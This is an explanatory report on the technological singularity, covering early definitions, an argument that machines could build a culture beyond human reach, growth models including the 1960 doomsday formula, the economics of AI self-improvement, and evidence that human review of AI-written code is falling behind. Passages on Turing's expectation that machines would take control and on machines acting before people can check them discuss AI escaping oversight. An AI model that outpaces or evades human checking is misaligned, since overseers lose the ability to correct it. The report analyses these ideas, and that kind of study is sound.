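# The technological singularity and the argument that machines could leave human culture behind

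## What the singularity means, and the argument about human culture

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in the history of technology. Writers define it differently, but in one sense it is the point at which technology changes faster than people can master it, meaning that they can no longer collectively understand, check, direct and absorb a technology in time to affect what it does. According to a further argument that builds on this idea, if machines learned and communicated faster than people, they would have reason not to wait for humans and could in time sustain a culture of their own without further human contribution. The point at which they could do so is nicknamed "escape velocity" from human culture, after the speed at which a spacecraft can switch off its engines and still leave the Earth for good.

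The claim compares how fast technology grows with how fast people master it. If T is the technology in use and M is the part of it that people have mastered, the backlog is T − M, which grows whenever T grows faster than M. This can happen even if technology doesn't accelerate. An office that receives twelve forms a day and can process ten falls two forms further behind every day, even though both rates stay the same. A singularity requires the backlog to keep growing, so a single bad month isn't enough, because the office may catch up in the next one. Nobody has a unit for measuring T or M, so the formula expresses the claim but can't be used to date a singularity.

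### Other senses of the word

The oldest known use of the word "singularity" for technology comes from a memorial essay. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing. They had discussed how accelerating technology and changes in how people live seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life in its familiar form "could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The passage is thin evidence of what von Neumann believed, because Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, did not say which of them chose the word, and moved straight on to his friend's sense of humour. Ulam does not mention thinking machines in the passage. Just before it, he describes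 von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about science, so the context was already partly cultural.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence "far behind". Good (1962) had earlier described the steps more concretely. He reasoned that human beings took only a small part of evolutionary time to evolve, so most of the difficulty must lie in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that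 of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's inference from evolutionary time to engineering cost is a guess, and he offered it as speculation.

Good's own term was "explosion". Later authors called it "the Singularity", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

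In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". The cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could arise in four ways: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. His definition concerns the limits of prediction, which he thought science-fiction writers had noticed first because their careful extrapolations now ran into an "opaque wall" a few decades ahead. But the ability to predict something is different from the ability to control it. A forecaster can see a hurricane coming for a week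 and be unable to stop it, and people have often learned to manage inventions that nobody foresaw.

Vinge himself supplies the best case for keeping the senses apart. Superhuman intelligence was for him the essence of the matter, and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He had in mind something like the future that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted, in which hardware becomes very powerful, nobody manages to automate the design work needed to push it further, and progress ends in a golden age. Vinge described this as the world in which the singularity fails to arrive. Under the mastery definition it has arrived already, at least for as long as the riches pile up faster than people can take them in. (Once progress stopped, people would have time to catch up, and Vinge did not explain why they never would.)

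An intelligence explosion also need not end human control. In the full passage that Vinge quotes, Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If that condition held, people could go on directing the results of the explosion, though they might not understand them. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would make all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

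In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) makes a further distinction, between machines becoming much more intelligent than people and machines gaining control of human fate. He expected the first within this century and thought the second might take much longer. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose growth curves did much to popularise the word, expects instead that people will develop together with the machines. The word's loose meaning affects how claims about the singularity can be understood. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that "we are now in the singularity" while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That can hardly be a singularity in Vinge's sense, though it might be one in the sense of lost mastery. From here on, this report uses "singularity" on its own in the mastery sense.

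### What mastery consists of

The definition includes four abilities. Understanding a technology means being able to explain how it works and predict what it will do in new conditions. Checking it means finding out whether a particular product or result is sound. Directing it means being able to steer, change or stop it. Absorbing it means fitting it into skills, customs and laws so that people other than its inventors can live with it.

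People can adopt a technique without understanding it. Levy notes that many traditional food taboos protect the people who keep them, although those people often cannot explain why. People can also check a technique and fail to notice that it is harming them. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia copied the cakes that Aboriginal Australians made from the nardoo plant. They ground the seeds and mixed the powder with water, but they missed the roasting that came first. The cakes satisfied their hunger, which was the only test they had, but deprived them of vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths. Even people who understand a technology may be unable to control it. The author of a computer virus may know every line of its code and still be unable to stop it from spreading.

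Timing is part of all four. Even a correct check gives no control over a machine's action if it comes after the machine has acted. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was already stressing this problem around 1960.

Complaints that "people" cannot keep up with technology are also hard to assess until someone says which people. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that no single brain could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. So by the 1950s one of the century's strongest mathematicians could not master his own subject, though mathematicians collectively plainly could. An institution can also lack knowledge that humanity has. For example, a ministry may have to make decisions about software that it cannot check, even though the supplier understands it perfectly well.

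Individuals have long been unable to understand or check everything in their culture, and this is mostly harmless because other people do it for them. A singularity requires this division of labour to fail, either because nobody understands or checks something in time, or because those who do cannot get their knowledge to anyone able to act.

### Culture and cumulative culture

*Machine Culture*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, defines culture as information that affects the behaviour of individuals who acquire it from others of their species through teaching, imitation or other social means. For example, a child who learns from a parent how to bake bread has acquired culture.

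Bread is also an example of cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what it inherits and improves on it until the result exceeds anything one person could invent. The recipe depends on wheat that farmers bred from wild grasses, a way to mill it, a way to keep yeast alive between batches, and an oven. A baker needs to know almost none of this history, but someone starting alone with wild grass, however clever, would not make a loaf in a lifetime.

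Levy uses such cases to argue that culture explains human success better than raw intelligence does. His main evidence is a natural experiment in the Arctic. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships stuck fast in the ice at King William Island, which the Netsilik Inuit regard as rich in resources, and every man died. About half a century later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived, because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed. Two expeditions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways too, but it seems unlikely that Amundsen survived because he was more intelligent than all the British officers combined.

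Levy also describes an experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello in which an adult used a rake the wrong way round to pull in sweets, so that many slipped between the tines. Chimpanzees flipped the rake over and did better, while children tended to copy the adult. Copying was less effective in this task, but a species that copies faithfully will keep the roasting step in the nardoo recipe even when nobody knows what it is for.

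If Levy is right, a machine needs more than speed or cleverness to have a culture. It would also have to pass on what it finds, keep it, and build on what other machines have passed on. Levy sees no obstacle in principle to this, and expects a "cultural ratchet" in which machines improve the process itself.

Machines already take part in human culture. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call culture that machines mediate or generate "machine culture", and argue that intelligent machines are changing all three processes by which culture evolves: variation, transmission and selection. Generative software produces new pictures and texts, and recommender systems affect which of them reach an audience. The restriction to "others of their species" no longer fits very well, since people and machines now learn from each other. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development expects mixed groups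 of humans and machines to compete with one another. People in such groups still supply material and make choices. Escape velocity is the much stronger idea that machine culture would go on developing even if people stopped contributing. The roboticist Hans Moravec put forward a similar idea in the 1980s.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology comes to change faster than people can master it.
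2. Machines learn, and pass on what they have learned to one another, faster than people do.
3. The machines do not slow down to the pace of people.
4. The culture that the machines build up becomes self-sustaining, so that it develops without further human contribution.
5. People lose influence over that culture and over what it does.

Several of these could be true while others are false. Technology could advance faster than people can master it even without intelligent machines, as in Vinge's scenario of more technical riches than people can absorb. Machines could also learn very quickly in a field that people still understand and control. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player, but people still understand the rules, can check the result, and decide when to switch the program off.

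Speed also does not determine whether a machine will wait for people. A pocket calculator finishes a sum long before its owner has thought of the next one, then sits idle until the owner enters it. The claim that machines will not slow down therefore needs separate support, either from what the machines aim at or from what their builders want. Vinge relied mainly on the builders, arguing that the advantages of automation are so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

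A machine's self-sufficiency depends on where it gets what it needs. If it learns from human writing and runs on electricity from human-run power stations, it has no independent culture, even if it learns quickly and is unwilling to wait for people.

Loss of influence is the step most easily confused with independence, but either can happen without the other. Musicians supply the songs on a streaming service, but software affects which songs listeners find, so people can lose influence over a system that still needs their work. A culture that could survive alone may also stay open to outsiders, as French cooking borrows from Italian cooking but would continue without it. Levy is optimistic for a similar reason. He argues that groups reason better when their members really disagree, so machines with their own culture would have reason to keep human beings flourishing as a source of different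 views. He concedes that machines might simulate this diversity instead, which is a large concession because his argument then holds only while real people remain a better source of disagreement than simulated ones.

Some of the steps support each other. Machines that learn very fast and never slow down would produce new technology, so evidence for both claims is also evidence that human mastery will fail. The support is much weaker in the other direction. If a parliament needs ten years to regulate a new chemical, that is evidence that people are slow, but not evidence about whether machines could sustain a culture. The complete argument needs all five steps, so someone who gives each a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 33 per cent.

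Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, put most of this into a single paragraph of a lecture. The lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), begins with a machine that learns from human culture. A schoolmaster teaches it through a typewriter keyboard, and it spends most of its time on games such as chess and Go. It remembers every statement and every move, and looks up how similar choices turned out before. The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing supposed that late in its education the machine would probably investigate for itself the rules by which it makes its choices.

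He then asked what would follow if such machines were possible. He thought intellectuals would fear for their jobs, probably mistakenly, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence "up to the standard set by the machines". Once machine thinking started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear they would supplant humans.

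The remarks about dying and conversing are the cultural part of the argument. Humans have to teach each generation from the beginning, whereas machines that keep what they know and exchange it would have the retention and transmission that cumulative culture requires. Readers can easily miss this because the passage often circulates in a shortened form. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, uses an ellipsis between "feeble powers" and the taking of control, which leaves out the conversation among the machines.

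Even in full, the paragraph leaves much of the reasoning behind "therefore" unstated. Machines that outstrip people and sharpen one another's wits might still wait for instructions and depend on the mechanic who, earlier in the lecture, keeps the machine in running order. Turing gave no reason why they would stop taking instructions, or why the schoolmaster's two keys would no longer work.

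## Whether technological growth can speed up without limit

Most growth curves never become vertical, though predictions about the future of technology often show one that does. Whether technology could follow such a curve depends on how strongly each advance speeds up the next.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, like the money in a jar that receives £100 each January. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage every year, like the balance of a bank account that pays 2 per cent interest and doubles about every 35 years, however much it holds. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, which exponential growth never reaches.

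A single equation covers all of these cases:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, k sets the pace, and a measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If a = −1, x drops out and growth is linear. If a = 0, growth is proportional to x and therefore exponential. Between those values, x gains more each year than the year before, but the gain is a shrinking percentage of the total. Any a above zero leads to infinity. Starting from a value x0, the solution is

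x(t) = x0 / (1 − a·k·x0^a·t)^(1/a)

and the expression in brackets reaches zero at the blow-up time

T = 1/(a·k·x0^a)

(T is a length of time here, not the stock of technology.)

If a = 1, x0 = 1 and k = 0.02, the quantity starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, like the bank account, and T is 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into the 50 years. After 49 years x has reached 50, while the bank account has not yet tripled.

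The blow-up time T depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. With a = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, T is 500 years, so growth that is heading for infinity can still look ordinary for several lifetimes. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by time T.

### The population formula for November 2026

One such date has recently passed. In November 1960 the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would reach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They wrote that future generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

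Their reasoning began with fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food and stop multiplying when the bottle gets crowded. People can communicate and cooperate, so the authors supposed that a larger population would be better at overcoming its environment and would therefore grow faster. They made the growth rate increase with the number of people N, which gives the equation above with a positive a. They then fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

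N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent 0.99 corresponds to a value of a of about 1.01, so humanity had apparently been following almost the same kind of curve as the worked example. The typical error of the fit was about 7 per cent. The authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, and according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), von Foerster picked 13 November partly because it was his birthday.

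Entering later years into the formula gives these results:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2011 | 11.6 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The joke was a decent population forecast for a generation. In an essay for *Science* in October 2026, summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that hyperbolic growth had predicted population better than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

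The formula failed because the causes of the acceleration were temporary. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explained in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* ("Why the world won't end on 13 November 2026 after all") that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once most children survived, falling mortality could add little more growth. Faster growth would have required more births per woman, which has a biological limit, and people almost everywhere came to want about two children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared.

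The pattern had not held for all of the past either. Birchenall estimates that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the curve to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was exponential at first, with the population doubling about every 2,000 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His fitted curve reaches infinity in 2030. That is close to the date from a fit made more than sixty years earlier, but with about 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, the agreement is no reason to expect anything to happen then.

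On the day itself, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference". Hindustan Times reports that many of them were thinking about AI, since the heads of the large AI companies warn that machines may soon be able to improve themselves faster and faster.

The failed date shows that a formula can match two millennia of data and break down within a working lifetime, so a smooth curve through a few decades of computing is weak evidence about the next few. Judging whether growth will keep accelerating requires knowing what drives it and whether that driver can continue. AI research does not depend on birth rates, so the end of the population boom doesn't show when AI might reach its limits. Ediev thinks von Foerster may have found a real feedback, in which more people produced more knowledge and more knowledge kept more people alive, though it couldn't continue indefinitely. Birchenall similarly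 writes that today's rates of progress in AI may be real and have serious consequences without leading inevitably to endless acceleration. Growth can still be large without becoming infinite, as with the world's population, which has nearly tripled since 1960.

### Accelerating returns and the feedback argument

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a more general claim about history. In a 2001 essay of that name, he argued that technological progress speeds up because people use the best tools of each stage to build the next. For example, engineers now design computer chips on computers, which the designers of the first chips could not do. He accepted that any single technology eventually slows down, but expected another to take over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He estimated that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of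 the year 2000.

Kurzweil's curves are exponential or, in places, doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate also grows exponentially. Even a double exponential has a finite value on every date, so his law does not strictly lead to a finite-time singularity. But like the population formula, it has the weakness of turning a past pattern into a law. New technologies have replaced exhausted ones several times, but the next replacement may not arrive on time.

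Another version of the argument, a modern form of Good's intelligence explosion, relies instead on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which can then do more of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes how this began at the company in *When AI builds itself*. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code. They then started to copy short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files.

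Many technologies have this kind of feedback, and most don't grow explosively. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be to outweigh them.

Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. On one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year. Whether such progress speeds up depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. If the elasticity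 is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls towards zero. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps increasing, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". This elasticity is the exponent 1 + a from the growth equation, so their condition for acceleration is that a is above zero.

Efficiency affects later discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

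effect of past discoveries + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose the first term is 0.4, and 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable. If each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.2 per cent to the flow of discoveries, the total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and progress dwindles even though AI is doing useful research. If each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.4 per cent, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. In this model, an intelligence explosion happens only if the total exceeds 1, so fully automating research is not enough by itself. Good, by contrast, had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

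### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth predicted by the hypothesis is so extraordinary that the prediction needs unusually strong evidence. He also argues that there are good reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

One of these is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. This means that the effect of past discoveries in the condition above is small. Cunningham and colleagues agree that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software suggest the same.

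A defender of the feedback argument can accept all of this and reply that AI may be able to supply the extra research effort that harder ideas require. The chip industry had to wait for universities to train its researchers, but a company with one AI system that can do research can run thousands of copies of it. This reply is good but incomplete, because the copies need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments.

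Thorstad argues that speeding up most of a process does little good if one essential part stays slow. This bottleneck may be a step that only humans can do, or it may be computing power or data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If good research requires many experiments, a cleverer researcher with the same number of chips may not get much further.

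Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power. AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, so it now needs 0.05 units, but can't improve the other. The total falls from 100 units to 50.05, and further improvements to the first process could save at most another 0.05. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of its own development than with others, causing "growth spurts" that end when the parts it helps less become the constraint. Some improvements also have a low limit. Software that already uses a chip at half its theoretical maximum can at most become twice as efficient.

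Money may ease some of these bottlenecks. If better AI earns more revenue, its developer can buy more chips and data, which creates a second, slower feedback through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues leave this feedback out of their main estimate. No one knows how far extra intelligence can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two members of Cunningham's team reviewed the possible bottlenecks and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They concluded that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, which is compatible with thinking that one is unlikely.

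Thorstad also argues that intelligence tends to grow slowly even when its inputs grow fast. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, so exponential growth in hardware has produced linear growth in skill. But whether growth is linear depends on the unit. If chess players measured skill by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs would have improved exponentially. The condition for acceleration avoids this problem, because changing the unit of capability makes one of the two effects in the brackets larger and the other smaller in the same proportion. Acceleration depends on how much additional research the better AI gets done, which can in principle be measured without settling what intelligence is.

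Even if the loop proves strong enough, it might rapidly accelerate AI research without doing the same for much of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to optimise algorithms from the broad abilities that other work requires. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but testing whether a new drug is safe or a new school curriculum works takes much longer.

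### What measurements show in late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. On their figures, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain per point since the arrival of coding agents is about 9 per cent. At that rate, AI supplies about 60 per cent of the growth in research effort that steady progress would require, and the rest has to come from more people and more chips.

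This estimate could easily be wrong. The authors assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. If that figure is right and the others don't change, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and AI has already passed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the authors assumed, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold rises. They describe the calculation as very rough, and think that the feedback has been getting stronger.

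The 9 per cent figure is based on engineers' self-reports, which may not be a good guide to how fast research advances. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of roughly 4. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Favaro and Clark. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. These findings need not conflict, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may spend the saved time waiting for an experiment to finish, or may write less important code.

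AI has done less well in more direct tests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have together made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, much of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy an improvement of about 4 per cent, but the agents made only small contributions. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the agents started from code that people had already improved 78 times.

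That starting point matters because the easy improvements had already been made. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Several prominent researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, have said that AI so far picks only the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, a company that first sets agents to work on its code may see a burst of improvements that it cannot repeat until the agents can make harder ones.

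Measurements of AI ability are easier to find than measurements of research. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes in 50 per cent of attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 per cent success.

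Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time, but so would a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one. Telling them apart would require seeing whether the doubling time keeps getting shorter. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and the best models of spring 2026 had already reached that level. The measure therefore becomes unreliable at the point where the two kinds of growth would begin to differ.

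Epoch's index has no such ceiling yet, and its best score has risen at a fairly steady rate recently. After April 2024 the score rose by around 15 points a year, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. If equal steps on the index represent equal percentage gains in ability, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then ability has grown exponentially, at a rate that increased once and has since held steady.

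Steady growth in the index also doesn't show how AI would progress without growing inputs. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review, and companies have hired researchers at a similar rate. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress would speed up even if these inputs stopped growing. Nobody has tested this by holding the inputs fixed, and companies competing for the lead have little reason to.

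### A faster rate is enough

How dramatic an intelligence explosion looks also depends on the observer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a society of minds that run on computers. If everything in that society sped up, including its members' thoughts, they would notice no change among themselves, but the outside world would seem to slow down. People outside would see the society's activity speed up until they could no longer follow it. Hutter also distinguished speed from intelligence, since a mind that thinks the same thoughts a thousand times faster is no more intelligent.

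Suppose the researchers in such a society make themselves 2 per cent faster in every year that they experience. By their own clocks, their speed grows exponentially, doubling about every 35 years, and never becomes infinite. By an outside clock, the growth is hyperbolic. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5, and the formula reaches infinity after 50. After 49 outside years, the researchers would have lived through about 196 years of their own and would be thinking 50 times as fast as when they began. Physical limits might stop the acceleration there, but outsiders would have lost track of the researchers long before then.

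People can also fall behind technology without any explosion in its growth. If technology grows by 7 per cent a year and people's mastery of it by 3 per cent, both starting at 100, technology reaches 197 and mastery 134 after ten years. After twenty years, technology is at 387 and mastery at 181, so people have mastered less than half of it. If technology then stopped growing, people would need another 26 years to catch up.

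If Thorstad's objections are right, a finite-time singularity is very unlikely. The objections do much less to rule out a singularity in the sense of lost mastery, which only requires technology to keep outpacing people.

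## How people fall behind in understanding, checking and governing technology

A machine that acts before people understand what it is doing can escape their control, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* against the common belief that machines can only do what their makers put into them and so must always remain under their makers' control.

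### Wiener's argument about speed

Wiener pointed to programs that learned to play draughts. They recorded past games and stopped from time to time to work out which features of a position had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in endgames, and Wiener thought the human brain was much better than any machine at the higher levels of logic, so his argument did not depend on machines being more intelligent than people.

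He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but he saw no reason why they should manage it in less time than the machine needs to act. If engineers take a month to explain a decision that a machine carries out in a second, the explanation comes too late to prevent any harm. He concluded that understanding must develop "pari passu" (at the same pace) with performance.

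An off switch solves this problem only if people know when to use it. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. He also imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The owner could stop it at any time, but would go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote that when people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure from the start that the machine has the purpose they really want.

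The argument is consistent with people safely using machines that act faster than people can think. A fuse cuts off a current faster than anyone could react, and it is safe because engineers worked out beforehand what it would do. Predicting behaviour is harder with a machine that learns, since its behaviour may change after engineers have examined it. It is harder still if new machines, or new products of machines, arrive faster than people can examine them.

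### A simple model of checking

Suppose that a group of people can check everything a set of machines produces today. The machines' output then doubles every four months, while the group's capacity for checking doubles every year. Both rates are invented for illustration. (Some measures of AI ability have doubled about every four months, but they concern the length of tasks, not the amount of output.) After t years, the share that the group can check is

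2^t / 2^(3t) = 2^(−2t)

which halves every six months:

| Years | Output | Checking capacity | Share the group can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | about 6% |
| 3 | 512 | 8 | about 1.6% |

Spare capacity only delays the fall in the share of output a group can check. A group that starts with four times the capacity it needs can check everything for one year, after which the share halves every six months as before. To keep up permanently, the group would have to increase its capacity as fast as the output grows.

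How much the unchecked part matters depends on the purpose of the check. To estimate how common errors are, the group can check a random sample. Checking 400 items gives the error rate to within about 5 percentage points, whether the machines have produced ten thousand items or ten million. But if a single error could be disastrous, a random sample is poor protection, because a group that checks 6 per cent of the items has a 94 per cent chance of missing that error.

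The model also leaves out the quality of the output. Machines that make fewer errors need less checking, but after two years of this growth, the error rate would have to fall to 1/64 of its starting level just to keep the number of errors constant.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

At software companies, a programmer proposes each change to the shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the company merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and uses colleagues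 whose AI use had not changed to account for other changes at the company.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. How much of the increase AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46, but some of their other methods gave smaller effects.

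The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

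The model of checking predicts the second row quite well. If each reviewer can carefully read only a fixed number of pull requests, the share read carefully should fall to 1.5/3.1, or about 48 per cent, of its old value. That would be 19 per cent of all pull requests, and the actual figure was 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

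He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which they describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence by itself, because a company that reviews more leniently can merge bad code as easily as good. Better evidence comes from what happened after merging. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

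These results count against the idea that skipping human review quickly fills a product with errors. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. The researchers warn that their measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and that developers may have used AI for the safer changes. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among staff. If about a third of the changes go unread by any colleague, fewer people will know how the product works, even if it works well. The study did not measure this loss of understanding.

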